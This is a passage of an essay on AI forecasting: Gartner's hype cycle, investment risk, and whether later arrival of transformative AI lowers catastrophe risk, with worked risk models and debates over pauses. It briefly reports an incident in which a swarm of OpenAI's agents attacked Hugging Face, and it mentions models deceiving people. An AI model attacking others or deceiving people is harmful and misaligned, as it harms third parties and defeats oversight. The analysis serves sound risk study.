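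The second reading fits the evidence better. Many executives and journalists became more sceptical, and many custom projects failed, but there is little sign that this slowed overall use or investment. The strongest objection is that the same inflated expectations could be driving the rise in revenue and adoption, in which case the real fall has yet to come.

### Whether a fall in 2027 would still fit

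A fall is possible. Gartner (2026) estimated in October that if AI companies keep investing at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be at risk of being written down by the end of 2030. To cover their announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return, data-centre owners would need a cumulative $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $1.7 trillion a year, about 16 times the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic in the table. Data-centre owners have other customers, but they still need very fast growth.

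A believer in the hype cycle could make it fit either outcome, by calling 2022 to 2026 one long peak if investment collapsed in 2027, or by placing the trough in 2025 if it did not. A collapse in investment would not show that the technology had disappointed its users. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value after the dot-com boom, while the number of internet users kept rising.

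Changing labels also makes the hype cycle harder to disprove. BigDATAwire noted that generative AI was on Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies but not the 2025 one. In 2026 Gartner put "agentic AI" at the peak, and its Japanese branch put "frontier AI" there too, according to @IT's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期* (2026). Frontier AI there means the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are the latest versions of generative AI, a technology Gartner has in the trough. A crash in 2027 could therefore count as the trough for agents or frontier AI, while generative AI continued up the slope.

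Technologies can also move backwards on the hype cycle. Cloud AI services went from the slope in 2023 to the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner explained that new generative AI services had brought problems with capacity, reliability and cost. This is a sensible account of the market, but the hype cycle can't be used to predict a technology's next move if it allows movement in either direction.

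Gartner's forecasts with specific dates are easier to check. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that generative AI for procurement, the buying of a company's supplies, would reach the plateau within two years. A year later, Gartner (2025) announced that this use had entered the trough. In October 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that by 2026 more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them, up from less than 5 percent. This forecast is less informative because a firm that tried a model once would count, so it could come true even if generative AI made little difference to any firm's business.

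A fair test of the hype cycle would specify the technology, the measure and the dates in advance. For example, someone who expects a trough could predict that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the current Census question, will fall by at least a quarter from its peak before the end of 2028 and later pass that peak. Steady growth or a fall with no recovery would then count against the model.

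Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. In the survey behind Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner's forecast and the organisations' expectations could easily both come true, in which case agents would fail at many companies while many more adopted them.

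## Whether later arrival would lower the risk of catastrophe

If investment in AI collapsed in 2027, or AI companies missed the dates they had predicted for transformative AI for some other reason, many people would conclude that AI was less dangerous than they had been told. They might mean that a catastrophe is less likely in the next ten years, that one is less likely ever to happen, or that people can safely do less about it now. The first claim follows from later arrival, at least for catastrophes that only transformative AI could cause, but the other two need further argument.

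### Risk by arrival date

To find the total risk, a forecaster multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives in each year by the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then, and adds up the results:

*R* = Σ *p*ₜ × *r*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the chance that the technology arrives in year *t*, and *r*ₜ is the risk of catastrophe if it arrives in that year. The record of technologies arriving later or earlier than predicted provides evidence about *p* but almost none about *r*.

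In a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if AI arrives in 2030 and halves with each additional decade of preparation. If AI arrives in 2045 instead, the risk is 20 × 0.5^1.5, or about 7 percent.

Suppose that 2030 and 2045 are the only possible arrival dates and are equally likely. The total risk of catastrophe is then about 13.5 percent. If new evidence cuts the chance of arrival in 2030 from 50 to 20 percent, the risk of a catastrophe before 2040 falls from 10 to 4 percent, but the total falls only to 9.7 percent. If the risk given arrival were 20 percent whatever the date, the total would stay at 20 percent, and any catastrophe would tend to come later.

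Chips would probably keep improving in the meantime. Whoever found a working method could run it on far more computing power than anyone had in 2030, so AI might improve suddenly. Raising the 2045 figure by half to allow for this gives about 10.6 percent, still well below 20 percent. The hardware would have to multiply the risk by about 2.8 to cancel the benefit of preparation. Nobody has measured either the halving time or the hardware's effect on the risk.

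### What people could do with the extra years

Later arrival would give safety researchers more time to work out how to control AI systems and test whether the controls work. Governments could write laws and hire people who understand the technology. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI post, Sam Altman argues that a gradual transition would also let ordinary people and institutions adapt while the stakes are fairly low. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack has some protection even against an AI system that nobody foresaw.

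A delay would probably lower the risk more at some times than at others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them would have revealed little about these dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

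At the halving rate in the example, two extra years would lower a 20 percent risk only to 17.4 percent. Preparation would have to reduce the risk five times as fast to halve it in two years. That is possible, since researchers can now experiment on models that behave dangerously. But if Amodei is right about the bacteria, a delay long before the dangerous systems exist would lower the risk much less than its length suggests.

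Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a year or two is far too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. The disagreement is about how fast *r* falls, and there is no track record to settle it.

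Time alone does not make AI safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on people's choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If developers and governments did nothing in the 15 years before 2045, the risk in the example would still be 20 percent, or 30 percent after the allowance for hardware, in which case later arrival would have made a catastrophe more likely.

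### How a delay could backfire

Altman's 2023 post also contained the best-known argument for early arrival. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" (reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion). *Takeoff* is the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. He expected early arrival to make coordination easier and leave less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

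Altman later tried to raise money to manufacture chips, which would add to the world's computing power. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* treats this as inconsistent with his argument, and some readers on LessWrong suspected that the argument was a rationalisation. Perhaps it was, but an overhang would be just as dangerous whatever Altman's motives. OpenAI has since published a call for "extreme caution" and said it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

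One reader in the LessWrong discussion distinguished two ways AGI could arrive in ten years. Researchers might work on it continuously until they succeed, or they might stop for ten years and then succeed almost immediately after resuming. In the first case, people would have had ten years to get used to steadily better systems.

The reason for a delay therefore matters as much as its length. If AI is late because chips or electricity are scarce, there will be no large stock of unused computing power. If it is late because researchers lack a crucial idea, data centres built for ordinary AI products will be ready when someone has the idea, and safety researchers will have had little chance to study the resulting system. If capable AI exists but companies are slow to adopt it, researchers can study it in the meantime, but criminals can also use it.

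In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a government-imposed pause would probably backfire. Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models, so she expected them to make slower progress if the models stopped improving. She also expected a pause to create an overhang and to push research towards less careful countries. Her point about safety research is a good reason to doubt that the risk would halve every decade during a complete halt, but it is weaker for a delay in which the models keep improving slowly.

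A later date could also mean more competitors. In September 2026, a handful of people led most of the companies that could build the most advanced AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's call for slower progress. Public support is much easier to get than a binding promise, but even public support would be harder to get from fifty companies in a dozen countries.

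Competitors may still have less reason to hurry than people assume. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that a conventional arms race is a poor analogy for AI development because one side can win an arms race, whereas the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. A government that believed this would see little to gain from building it first.

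### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the risk of developing superintelligence with the risk of surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, developing it raises life expectancy when

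(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom also models how long to delay AI while safety improves. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. It is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they put less value on living for many centuries but almost as much on not dying soon.

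The table applies Bostrom's approach to the invented risks above, giving the chance that an average person alive in 2030 survives until AI arrives and then survives its arrival. Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, at which about 31 percent of people would die in 15 years. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day among roughly 8.2 billion people, about 11 percent would die in that time.

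| | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2045 | 2045, with extra hardware risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI kills everyone | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| Chance of surviving, Bostrom's death rate | 80% | 64% | 61% |
| Chance of surviving, present death rate | 80% | 82% | 79% |

With Bostrom's death rate, waiting until 2045 is clearly worse. The present death rate is slightly too low, because people alive in 2030 will grow older, but using it makes the two dates nearly equal, and the allowance for hardware is then enough to determine which is better. The case against a delay of this length therefore depends largely on a simplification in the model.

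It also depends on whose interests count. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he left out the perspective focused on existential risk, and that other factors would affect which date is best overall. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 7 percent could easily justify a 15-year wait, and Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing* "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

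Waiting also prolongs the danger from other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that safe AI might reduce. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, although it treats any such estimate as very speculative. If other threats had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, 15 years of waiting would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk. In the example, waiting lowers the risk from AI by 13 points before the allowance for hardware and about 9 after it, so other threats would have to be several times as dangerous to change the result.

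### Learning of a delay and causing one

Learning that AI will arrive late is different from delaying it, because a deliberate delay requires laws, treaties or public pressure, which have effects of their own. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, and enforcing the pause could require an oppressive system of control. None of these problems arises if AI turns out to be harder to build than people thought. Someone can therefore consistently welcome evidence that AI will be late and oppose a pause.

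Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, disputes the common belief that nobody could slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that people often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence that restraint is possible, and it also shows how much harm excessive caution can do. Grace has no strong view on whether people should slow AI, but thinks the first guess should be "probably".

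A deliberate slowdown may delay AI progress by less than it appears to. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model and are very uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of delay is plausible, because researchers can do other useful work while a training run is on hold.

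### Whether less should be done now

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell responds to the claim that it is too soon to worry about AI. He argues that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until it was close to start work on a solution. When to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the danger arrives.

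Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2035 to 2054, and that adequate preparation takes 15 years. People who start at the beginning of 2027 have a 35 percent chance of being too late. If they wait until 2032, the chance rises to 60 percent. Both figures would be lower if all the arrival dates were later. A delay in AI's arrival therefore makes preparation less urgent, but it may not be long enough for anyone to put the work off.

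The asteroid in Russell's analogy would be easier to prepare for than AI in one respect, because astronomers would know what was coming. Much of the work on AI safety can't be done until the systems it concerns exist. But training researchers, drafting laws and making hospitals harder to attack can start earlier, and these tasks are also likely to take the longest.

People who call for early action may lose credibility if AI arrives later than expected. Bostrom worries that a premature pause would look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. He also worries that if warnings went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them would be discredited. Something like this happened after March 2023, when Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than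 GPT-4. According to the Indian Express, people who warned of existential risk came to be mocked as "AI doomers". Yet by September 2026, Amodei and Altman, neither of whom had signed the letter, were both calling for slower progress. New evidence evidently mattered more to Amodei than the earlier false start, since his reasons included an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

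A missed date is a reason to distrust a forecaster's next date, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI will be when it arrives. Even a forecast of catastrophe by a certain year may remain credible after that year passes without one. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A reader might think the true chance is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. If humanity is still alive in 2036, that reader should lower the probability that the warning was right from 50 percent to only about 47 percent.
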